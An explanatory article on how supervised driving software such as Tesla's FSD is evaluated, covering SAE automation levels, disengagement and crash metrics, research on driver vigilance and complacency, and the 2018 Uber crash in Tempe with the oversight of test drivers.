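# Evaluating supervised driving software: disengagement counts, driver attention and attention warnings

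## Who drives and who watches in supervised driving

In supervised driving, software steers, accelerates, brakes and follows a route while a human in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Car owners use it through products such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised. Companies that hope to run driverless cars also use it, with paid test drivers, while they test their software. In both cases, the safety of a trip depends on the software and the person together, which makes supervised driving hard to evaluate. A hundred miles without a crash may mean that the software drove well or that the person braked in time.

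### One short trip

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, covers a trip from start to finish. In the Netherlands edition of mid-2026, the owner accepts a notice on the touchscreen, watches a tutorial video and passes a short quiz before the car moves. An owner who answers a question wrong has to retake the quiz.

The owner then fastens the seat belt, enters the destination and touches a start button. The car shifts out of Park and leaves the parking space, and a steering-wheel icon on the instrument panel turns from grey to blue. From this point the software steers, keeps its distance from the car ahead, stops at red lights, and changes lanes without waiting for the owner to confirm. In Tesla's example, the software slows or stops when another car backs out of a driveway. If that car halts halfway across the lane, the software steers around it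 where there is room.

The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla tells drivers never to assume that the car will stop or go at an intersection, because that decision remains theirs. A cabin camera tracks whether drivers have their eyes on the road and their hands free to grab the wheel. If a driver keeps looking away, an attention warning appears on the instrument panel until the driver looks back at the road. Whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel varies by car. Tesla requires it throughout in a Mexican edition of the manual for Model S cars from 2012 to 2020.

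Roadworks then narrow the street, the car does not slow as the owner would like, and the owner presses the brake. This is a takeover, in which the human resumes control from the software. Turning the wheel or pressing a button on it has the same effect. Pressing the accelerator speeds up the car but leaves the software engaged, and Tesla warns that the car may then fail to brake for obstacles. Tesla also suggests pressing the accelerator lightly when the car hesitates at a stop sign, so a driver can correct the software without switching it off.

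The owner in that example took over unprompted, but the car can also initiate a takeover. When the software can no longer steer, the car warns the driver with a chime and a message that self-driving is aborting, and the driver must take the wheel immediately. The software also switches off when someone opens a door or releases the driver's seat belt, when automatic emergency braking activates, or when the driver ignores repeated attention warnings. All of these are disengagements in the sense of a switch out of automated mode, though few people would consider a disengagement caused by an opened door to be a software failure.

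According to Tesla's release notes of September 2026, which the owners' app Tessie reproduces in *Version 2026.27.6*, the car's screen lets the driver select a reason after a takeover. It also shows the distance driven since the last intervention and the driver's longest streak without one. Wanting to keep a streak may give some drivers a small reason to let a doubtful manoeuvre continue. Tesla does not penalise takeovers, but it suspends the feature for a week after five "strikeouts", which are trips on which the driver ignored so many warnings that the software shut off for the rest of the drive.

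At the shop the car finds a parking space, or pulls over at the kerb, and shifts itself into Park.

### The driving task and the levels

Deciding who was driving on that trip requires a definition of driving. Engineers and regulators use the term "dynamic driving task". The 2026 rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* define it as all the real-time functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic. They list steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination or scheduling a trip is not part of the task.

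SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels by how they divide the driving task between software and human. The scale starts at Level 0, and supervised driving concerns Levels 2 to 5.

| SAE level | What the software does by design | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road throughout and correct the software at any moment |
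| 3 | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions | Drive when the system requests it; no need to watch until then |
| 4 | Performs the whole task under set conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Performs the whole task in all conditions | Nothing |

The clearest division is between Level 2, which is driver assistance, and Level 3. According to SAE's chart, quoted by the news site Teslarati, a person using a Level 2 feature is driving and must supervise it constantly, while a person using a feature at Levels 3 to 5 is not driving, even in the driver's seat. California accordingly reserves the name "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5.

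Level 3 and Level 4 differ in the fallback, what happens when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions it can handle. At Level 3 the human may have to step in, while a Level 4 system has to reach what the rules call a minimal risk condition by itself, which in practice means a stable stop.

The "set conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain, meaning the kinds of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day for which the maker designed a system. Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers, operates at Level 4 within areas it has mapped, as TechSpot noted in August 2026. FSD Supervised has a far wider domain. Tesla invites owners to use it on any type of road, at any speed below 85 miles per hour, according to its US support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

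Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, another chapter of the manual, lists situations in which the driver may have to intervene, including construction zones, debris, unprotected turns across fast traffic, and narrow roads with oncoming cars. It adds that the car can swerve suddenly in conditions that look ordinary. Drivers can have the software on in all of these situations, so they all fall within its domain. Because the domain is so broad, the driver has to recognise the limits of the software's competence, whereas a Level 4 car has to recognise its own limits and stop.

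A car's automation level describes what the maker designed the system to do and what duty this leaves to the human. It does not measure how well the car drives. A Level 4 prototype in its first week on the road might need human help every few miles, and a Level 2 car might go a thousand miles without any, but neither would change level. Under California's rules, an autonomous test vehicle keeps that status even when a person on board monitors it and stands ready to take over.

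Because the classification depends on design and intention, a company has some room to choose it. The choice can affect what the company has to report, for example, since California's testing reports leave out Level 2 systems. However, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles need not accept the company's description, and may also consider demonstrations of the technology, reports from other agencies and media coverage.

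### Test drivers and owners

A test driver and a Tesla owner both sit behind a steering wheel that turns by itself, but their situations differ in almost every other way.

A test driver is hired or contracted by a company, which trains the driver on the particular vehicle, sets the route and hours, and pays for time spent watching. The company wants to hear about faults, so taking over is part of the job. California requires a test driver to hold the right class of licence, to monitor both the surroundings and the system's performance, and to be able to take over at any time and perform the fallback immediately. The state uses the word "driver" for the person in physical control when the vehicle is out of autonomous mode, so a test driver is a supervisor while the software drives.

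An owner is the driver for the whole trip. "You are driving Model S at all times," Tesla writes in the manual, and it holds the owner responsible for the car's speed whether the software is on or off. This does not fully shield Tesla from liability. In 2025 a Miami jury found the company partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its more basic system, and ordered it to pay $243 million. The owner's training is the video and the quiz. The owner is not paid to watch and has no set shifts. The owner is driving to get somewhere, and quite possibly bought the software to have less to do on the way.

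A company can turn down a test driver with slow reactions, but an owner needs only a licence and a car to supervise the software. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses FSD Supervised for errands and family visits. Brian White, a trial lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would gain most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. Some evidence supports this worry. University of Iowa researchers found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more often at fault than middle-aged drivers in crashes at traffic signals, possibly because of weaker vision or slower reactions. Whether such drivers are better or worse off with the software depends on how often it errs and how they would have driven without it.

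Some people fit neither description well. TechSpot interviewed Hashimi, an Uber driver who lets his Tesla Model Y do much of the driving. He is paid while he watches the software, as a test driver is, but he has an owner's legal duty and no employer trying to find the software's faults. His score in Uber's app, which tracks braking and acceleration, rose from 70% to 98% with the software driving. On one trip, the car stopped for two pedestrians in the road whom he had not noticed.

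### FSD Supervised in late 2026

Tesla's FSD, the best-known consumer system, is changing versions. Tesla was still sending out version 14.3.13 in late October 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes*, 2026). Version 15 reached a first wave of customers on November 21, with a wider release planned for December (Faisal, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, 2026), so most owners were probably still using some form of version 14 at the start of December.

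Version 14 already covers an entire ordinary journey. Tesla's July release notes, in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.10* (2026), list starting from a parked position, changing lanes, following the route through forks and turns, getting around vehicles and objects, and parking at the end. Version 15 adds a live picture of the street that shows the car's planned path, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Tesla also says the new version is better at spotting potholes, small animals and debris, and picks more suitable speeds in school zones and bad weather.

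The driver's duty has not changed. Tesla's US support page states that its features do not make the car autonomous or replace the driver. It requires active supervision, additional caution and continued attention, and tells drivers, "Do not become complacent." The Australian page, in a copy from August 2026, lists the same requirements. Osmonbekov confirmed in late November, as version 15 was going out, that the company still requires a driver to monitor the road. Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers about what the software could do.

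### Warnings, disengagements and crashes

Three quantities do most of the work in arguments over whether supervised driving is safe.

Attention warnings may not accurately measure how often drivers stop watching, because they depend on what the camera can detect. In an August 2026 edition of the limitations chapter, Tesla cautions that the monitoring may miss an inattentive driver, so the absence of a warning does not mean it is safe to stop paying attention.

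Drivers sometimes disengage the software when nothing dangerous has happened, so a plain count of disengagements may not show how often it fails. Nedelea recounts a test drive by Sawyer Merritt, who follows Tesla closely and tried version 15 for about 25 minutes. Merritt wanted a different parking space from the one the car had picked, but tapping it on the screen did nothing. He switched to manual, selected the space and re-engaged the software, which parked there without trouble. Because a plain count includes harmless cases like this one, companies often single out the serious ones. Tesla says that version 15 improves its rate of "critical interventions" 25-fold, but it has not published the starting figure. Faisal cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions for the new version, which would put the old one at about 2,000.

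Crash rates appear to measure the safety of the software and the supervising driver together. Tesla claims on its support pages that cars with FSD Supervised engaged have seven times fewer major and minor collisions. In a footnote on its Australian *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, Tesla explains that it compares worldwide data, excluding China, with an estimated US average. Motorway and city miles also carry different risks. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for European approval, splits collision rates by class of road and by whether the software or the human had control. Even during the miles assigned to the software, a person at the wheel could brake.

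## Why people stop watching software that seldom fails

A person at the wheel adds safety only by noticing that the software is about to go wrong and acting in time. As the software improves, it fails less often, and people tend to get worse at noticing when it does. Psychologists found this in studies of radar operators, pilots and industrial control room staff long before cars that could steer themselves went on sale. The decline has several causes, which call for different remedies. For example, a rest break helps a driver who is tired but not one who trusts the software too much.

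### Fatigue, lost skill and trust

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators, whose efficiency fell by about 10 to 15% after only 30 minutes. Mackworth recreated the job with a clock-like dial whose pointer jumped forward about once a second. Around a dozen times in half an hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice as far, and the participant had to press a button. In sessions that typically lasted two hours, accuracy dropped notably after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The RAF cut its operators' shifts sharply as a result.

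It is less clear how far this applies to driving. A driver also waits for rare events, but the view keeps changing, and the driver can talk, look around or switch the software off for a while. A stopped lorry also stays in view and gets bigger, unlike a double jump, which is over in a moment. Mackworth's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many hazards a driver will miss on a motorway, though detection probably declines somewhat over a long, uneventful drive.

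In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied the same finding to industrial plants, where automatic controls run the process and a human operator stands by in case of trouble. Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on something that hardly ever changes. Paid test drivers face the same difficulty. One was at the wheel in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

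Much of Bainbridge's argument, however, concerns an operator who does notice the fault. Manual skills fade without use, especially judging when and how strongly to correct, so a once-expert operator may overcorrect and make matters worse. The operator also has to step in when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. Operators also need time to build a sense of what the process is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who has to act within seconds doesn't have that time.

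Later researchers described this as a loss of situation awareness, or being "out of the loop". *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Endsley and Kiris in 1995. In the terms it adopts, a driver who steers and watches the road is in the loop, and one who has stopped watching is out of it. A driver who watches while the software steers is "on the loop", which is the best a hands-off supervisor can do.

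Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human. Tesla trains its owners with a video and a quiz. Bainbridge also worried that the operators of the day relied on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire. Most people who supervise driving software today likewise learned to drive without it. Those who use it for nearly every trip may lose some of their driving skill over the years, but a half-hour experiment is too short to detect that.

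Trust causes a different kind of lapse, which psychologists call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that people watch a machine less because it has worked well for a long time. Even a well-rested owner on a ten-minute errand can be complacent, and may feel that watching less is a sensible use of attention. The worst effects come the first time the machine fails. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites a pooled analysis of 18 studies, from fields including aviation and process control, in which more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of their situation and worse at recovering from surprises.

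In principle, the causes follow different patterns over time. Fatigue should build up during a trip and clear after a rest, while skill should fade over months or years. Complacency should grow with each mile the software drives without error and drop after a scare.

### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested 106 of the company's employees on a closed rural track in Sweden. None developed driving automation or worked as a test driver. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and kept its distance from a robot-controlled car ahead, at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car ahead swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react.

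The first 30 drivers received only a brief instruction to supervise, and the car gave no attention warnings. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch during the half-hour. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked for the obstacle by itself in this round, and only one driver steered before it braked.

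For the other 76, the car issued attention warnings and did not brake. Sixteen of them read a short manual about the car's limits, and the other 60 had training with videos, which explained that the car might not detect objects in the road. Twenty-one of the 76, or 28%, still hit the bag or the dummy car. The five who crashed in the manual-reading group all had their eyes on the road ahead for the last five seconds. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Among the trained drivers, nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to.

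The drivers who crashed differed from the others in how much they trusted the car to cope, with an average rating of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8. One said they had not intervened "because I trusted the car". Pipkorn and colleagues later used video of the same 76 drivers to time each step of the response. The crashers, all of whom were in the high-trust group, were generally later at every step, starting with the first visible sign of surprise, and some never put a hand on the wheel.

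The ratings need some caution because the drivers gave them after the event, when anyone who had just hit a dummy car had a motive to say that their own car should have avoided it. Looking away also mattered. In the trained group, 38% of drivers who crashed had glanced off the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a driver can see the hazard, have both hands on the wheel and still wait for the software to act.

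Seeing the car fail once did not seem to help drivers much with the next failure. In the manual-reading group, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag, and six of the 16 drivers did not stop it. Five of the 16 then hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers may have regained their trust in those 15 minutes, or that what drivers learn from a drift does not carry over to obstacles.

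The 28% is not an estimate of what happens on public roads, because the drivers knew they were in a study, test staff sat in the car, and there was no oncoming traffic. Some may have assumed nobody would let them get hurt. Victor and colleagues also had no group that drove by hand, so nobody knows how many of the same people would have hit a bag that appeared three seconds ahead of them in an ordinary car. A recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, makes that comparison. People made their first evasive move later and came closer to a collision when the software was driving than when they drove by hand.

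### Tesla owners on public roads

Test tracks are artificial, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fitted cameras to cars that people drive every day. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* covers 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways and examines whether drivers supervise less because Autopilot has been on for a long time. Much of the change came immediately after drivers engaged Autopilot, when glances down and towards the centre console rose above 18% and the proportion of hands-free driving went up by 32%. Fatigue cannot explain such a sudden change. Some of those glances may have been to check on the screen that Autopilot was on, but letting go of the wheel looks like a decision to let Autopilot drive.

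In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) used 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves, with no emergency, to build a statistical model of where drivers looked and for how long. They wanted to give other researchers a baseline for how attention shifts with automation. Because they left out critical moments, the model describes ordinary supervision and cannot be used to estimate how often drivers miss a failure.

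Drivers' attention may also decline more slowly, over weeks of use. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) summarises four-week field trials in which the odds of distraction and of hands-off driving rose from week to week while the software was on. Complacency would produce that pattern. The cars dated from 2017, however, and newer ones monitor their drivers differently.

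One large study appears to contradict all this. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reported in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) that drivers remained "functionally vigilant", meaning that they detected critical signals in time and chose sensibly when to drive and when to supervise. The data came from the wider *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), which records video and vehicle data over months or years of everyday driving. Drivers covered 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. The researchers went through 18,928 disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", in which something on the road posed a challenge. Several people judged each one until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they found no late responses.

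According to a reader's summary of the paper, Slashdot's *MIT Study*, the driver acted before the problem developed in about 91% of tricky situations. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, cited the result as evidence for Autopilot's safety.

Zero misses in 8,729 tricky situations is an impressive record, but the true rate could still be above zero. By a standard rule of thumb, when an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which here is about one miss in 2,900 tricky situations. Autopilot drove roughly 112,500 of the 323,384 total miles, so the data cannot exclude a miss every 37,500 Autopilot miles or so, a distance that a fleet of Teslas covers very quickly.

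The researchers' choice of cases is a bigger problem. They started from disengagements, so if a driver never noticed a hazard and the car got past it by luck, there may have been no disengagement to judge. The data also included no crashes. The sample was therefore short of the lapses that would have shown that drivers sometimes stop watching.

Edward Niedermeyer, an open critic of Fridman's work, raised further objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. The project recruited owners through flyers, social networks and forums, some of which attract Tesla enthusiasts and investors who might want Autopilot to look good. Other participants drove MIT's own cars, after a driving-record check and more training than a buyer gets. Niedermeyer credits the researchers with admitting some limits, such as a sample of tech-savvy owners that included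 no teenagers. Cameras may also change drivers' behaviour, although one participant guessed, in a comment under the Slashdot summary, that they thought about the cameras only 1% of the time.

The study's age matters more than any of this. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had even the second generation of Autopilot hardware, and most of the miles came from older software. If the annotated disengagements cover all the Autopilot driving, drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles. The Slashdot participant had learned that the car handled the crest of a hill badly, and watched for stopped cars, roadworks and exits. Fridman and colleagues suggested that drivers learned the system's limits from such frequent trouble, which kept them from trusting it too much. Their result is good evidence that people can supervise software that regularly needs intervention, but it has little bearing on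 software that goes thousands of miles without a serious error.

### What a faultless record does to a driver

The simulator experiment by Nkusi and colleagues comes close to testing the explanation that Fridman and colleagues offered. In Munich, 45 people each made five simulated 25-minute commutes, a day or two apart, in a car that drove itself through city streets. They could take their hands off the wheel, but the car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at once, or for ten seconds in any thirty.

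For 22 of the drivers, the software handled everything. The other 23 met five announced limits on each drive, such as heavy rain or a difficult left turn, where the car sounded an alert and handed over control four seconds later. Near the end of the fifth drive, both groups met a failure with no alert. A barricade blocked the lane behind a 10 km/h speed sign, and the car responded to neither. At 30 km/h, the car would reach the barricade 5.8 seconds after passing the sign.

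| | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Five announced limits per drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barricade | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the software's limits reacted sooner, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference between two collisions and one is too small to support a conclusion by itself. Both groups had their eyes off the road for about 20% of the drive, so a simple measure of attention would have shown little difference between them. Drivers with a faultless car tended to take longer single glances away from the road as the drives went on, though Nkusi and colleagues did not test that trend statistically.

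Some of the gap in reaction times may have existed from the start, because the researchers ran the two groups months apart instead of assigning people at random. The first group reported more trust in the car before its first drive, when nobody had yet encountered a limit, and more of the second group drove every day. Most participants were also young men. Still, the result agrees with the Volvo experiments and with Fridman's own explanation, and it appeared in less than two weeks.

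Bainbridge considered a version of the idea that carmakers should make their software fail now and then to keep people alert, and rejected it because operators would stop trusting the system. The Munich limits were different because the car announced them, so drivers learned where the software stopped being competent without experiencing an unannounced error. Nkusi and colleagues recommend that carmakers err on the side of too many such alerts.

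### How long a takeover takes

Much of the research on takeover time concerns Level 3, where the car asks the driver to resume control. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study of this kind, drivers had eight seconds after a visual and audible request to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that reviews of driver responses are based mainly on such studies. These studies are a poor guide to supervised driving, where the most dangerous errors occur without a request.

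A supervising driver has to see the hazard, work out that the software will not deal with it, choose a response and carry it out. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, drivers take at best a fraction of a second to start responding after a situation becomes visible, but this time varies greatly between people and settings and is longer in complex situations. Ordinary driving does not require working out what the software will do. Several of the Volvo drivers who crashed did not get past this step, and one recalled thinking at first that the car "might handle this". Drivers face a dilemma because braking whenever they are in doubt would defeat the purpose of the software, but waiting until they are certain uses up the time in which braking would work.

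Drivers also need time to catch up with what the car is doing after they take control. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the automation switched itself off, drivers took shorter looks at the road and kept switching between it and the instrument panel. They were probably trying to find out what had happened.

An average reaction time can hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine drivers in ten brake two seconds after a hazard comes into view, and the tenth takes 12 seconds. The mean is three seconds. If the hazard leaves four seconds to brake, the average driver appears to have a second to spare, yet one driver in ten hits it. The way reaction times are recorded can hide slow drivers further. Nkusi and colleagues gave anyone who never intervened a reaction time equal to the time left before the collision. This is reasonable,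 but if six seconds were left, a driver who would have taken 15 seconds is recorded as taking six. The share of drivers who respond in the time available is more useful than the mean.

### When better software makes a worse pair

The risk from the software and the driver together depends on two quantities:

unsaved failures per mile = failures per mile × chance that the driver misses a failure

A failure here is an error that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. A driver who reacts too late counts as having missed the failure. All the numbers in the table are invented.

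| Miles per failure | Chance the driver misses it | Miles per unsaved failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

In the first row, the software fails every 100 miles and the driver misses one failure in 1,000, so the driver misses a failure every 100,000 miles on average. In the fourth row, the software fails 100 times less often, once every 10,000 miles, but the driver misses one failure in five. The driver now misses a failure every 50,000 miles, which makes the software and driver together twice as dangerous as in the first row.

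That happens only if the driver's chance of missing a failure grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In the fourth row, failures are 100 times rarer, but the driver is 200 times more likely to miss each one. If the driver were only 50 times more likely to miss each one, as in the second row, the driver and software together would be twice as safe as before.

Let *F* be the failures per mile, and suppose the chance that the driver misses a failure grows in proportion to (1/*F*) raised to some power *a*. The number of missed failures per mile is then proportional to *F* raised to the power 1 − *a*. When *a* is below 1, better software always makes the driver and software safer as a pair. When *a* is exactly 1, the driver's growing inattention cancels every improvement, and when *a* is above 1, better software makes the pair less safe. The step from the first row to the fourth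 corresponds to an *a* of about 1.15.

The share of failures a driver misses cannot keep rising this steeply, because it cannot exceed 100%. A driver who starts by missing one failure in a thousand can get at most a thousand times worse. In the last row of the table, the driver is asleep for every trip, but the driver and software together are still ten times safer than in the first row because the software hardly ever needs help. The danger is between these extremes, when the software is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but still fails often enough to need an attentive driver.

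Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet 100 failures a year with the first system in the table and one with the second. The Munich experiment suggests that a change like this would matter, but it is not known whether real drivers get worse so quickly. No study has measured the chance of a miss on public roads as software went from one failure per hundred miles to one per ten thousand. Fridman's result of almost no misses can't fairly be compared with Volvo's 28% to prove the effect, since most of Fridman's tricky situations were ones that drivers saw coming, while Volvo's engineers staged an emergency with three seconds' notice.

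The share of failures that drivers miss also depends on which kinds remain. If engineers first fix the errors that drivers can easily anticipate, such as trouble at every hill crest, the remaining errors may be stranger and more sudden. Drivers would then miss a larger share of them even if they watched as carefully as before. If the software instead gets better at detecting when it is near its limits and alerting the driver early, drivers could miss a smaller share of failures even as failures become rarer.

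The same formula applies to Tesla's claim that version 15 improved critical interventions 25-fold. If interventions are a fair guide to failures, version 15 makes the driver and software together less safe only if drivers become more than 25 times as likely to miss a failure. Drivers who missed 1% of failures under version 14 would have to miss more than 25% under version 15. Drivers who already missed more than 4% would be safer even if they missed every failure under version 15. On those assumptions, version 15 probably leaves most drivers safer than version 14 did, at least at first.

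The gain from an update may shrink with time, because drivers' habits change more slowly than the software. At first, drivers still watch as closely as they did with the old version, so they get nearly the full benefit of the new one. Their attention may then decline over months of smooth driving. An update that makes the software worse at some manoeuvre is more worrying, because drivers still trust it as much as the better version and may discover the change only when the car fails to brake.

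## How test drivers are kept attentive

A company can do more to keep its test drivers attentive than a carmaker can do for owners, because it chooses and trains the drivers, sets their hours and can film them throughout the job. Uber's self-driving division did all of these things to some degree in 2018, when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian while the driver was looking down.

### The crash in Tempe

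At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver.

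| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
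| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

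Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. Uber had also set the car to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

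With those layers gone, Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the console. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

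Records from a video service showed that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone. The stream started a few minutes before the car reached a public road, when her attention had not yet had time to fade. If she was watching the show, this was probably a habit from earlier shifts. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

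Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for lacking measures against complacency.

### Selection and training

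Companies screen test drivers mainly by their driving records. Uber required applicants to be at least 21, with one to three years of driving experience, depending on age, and no more than three minor violations in the previous three years. Vasquez had two speeding violations in the two years before she started in June 2017, within Uber's limit. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, later suggested at least three years of driving experience, according to FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019).

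Requiring a clean driving record can weed out reckless drivers, but it does little to predict how someone will behave when the car drives itself and nothing happens for an hour. Uber's own assessments didn't detect Vasquez's inattention either. Uber never reprimanded her, and it gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which don't measure how much a driver watches the road.

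Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and ended with a mentor's approval. On a closed course, trainees encountered motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. The training therefore taught drivers to expect jaywalkers, which Uber's software could not handle. The NTSB concluded that neither inexperience nor lack of knowledge played a part in the crash.

Training helps drivers who don't know what to look for, but it helps much less when drivers know and still look elsewhere. Even attentive drivers may not apply their training, as the crashes of trained drivers in the Volvo experiment showed. After its crash, Uber required test drivers to complete at least 30 hours of instruction, including material on distraction and fatigue, before operating a car, and to recertify every year.

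SAE International published its *Guidelines for Safe On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* in 2015, three years before the crash. The NTSB notes that the guidelines covered driver training and oversight, and advised companies to move to more complex roads in stages. The consortium published its own best practice in November 2019, the month the NTSB adopted its report. AVSC (2019) covers driver selection, basic training, training on the automated system, first drives on public roads and periodic re-evaluation.

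SAE International then incorporated the consortium's material into its *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020). The revision also changed the document's status from an information report to a recommended practice, according to SAE's rationale. The document applies only to tests of Level 3 to 5 systems with a test driver on board, so companies testing driver assistance need other guidance, even though their drivers have to monitor the system in much the same way.

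AVSC describes the use of its best practice as "entirely voluntary", but some companies have invited outsiders to check their compliance. In 2021 the certification body TÜV SÜD audited how Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers, according to AVSC. An audit like this can show that a company has sound procedures, but it is weaker evidence that drivers follow them late in a shift. Uber, for example, had a rule against using phones, and one of its test drivers broke it.

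### Shift limits and breaks

At the time of the crash, Uber let its test drivers drive for up to ten hours and required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours. It also recommended a 20-minute break every two and a half hours. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it cut time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two.

The new limits are sensible, but they would not have prevented this crash. Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She had time to sleep for seven hours the night before, though she had also travelled to Tucson and back that day, more than 100 miles each way.

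Two hours is also much longer than the half-hour after which Mackworth's volunteers began to miss signals. If something similar happens in cars, a driver could spend three-quarters of each stint past that point. Shorter stints would help only if drivers recover during the break, and they would raise costs because a company would need more drivers to cover the same miles. Swapping seats with a colleague would avoid some of that cost, but it requires a second person in the car.

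### A second person in the car

Uber used to put two employees in each test car. When Vasquez began her training, one sat at the wheel and the other sat alongside with a laptop, recording anything unusual that the software or other road users did. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made it easier to record events, and using one person per car allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

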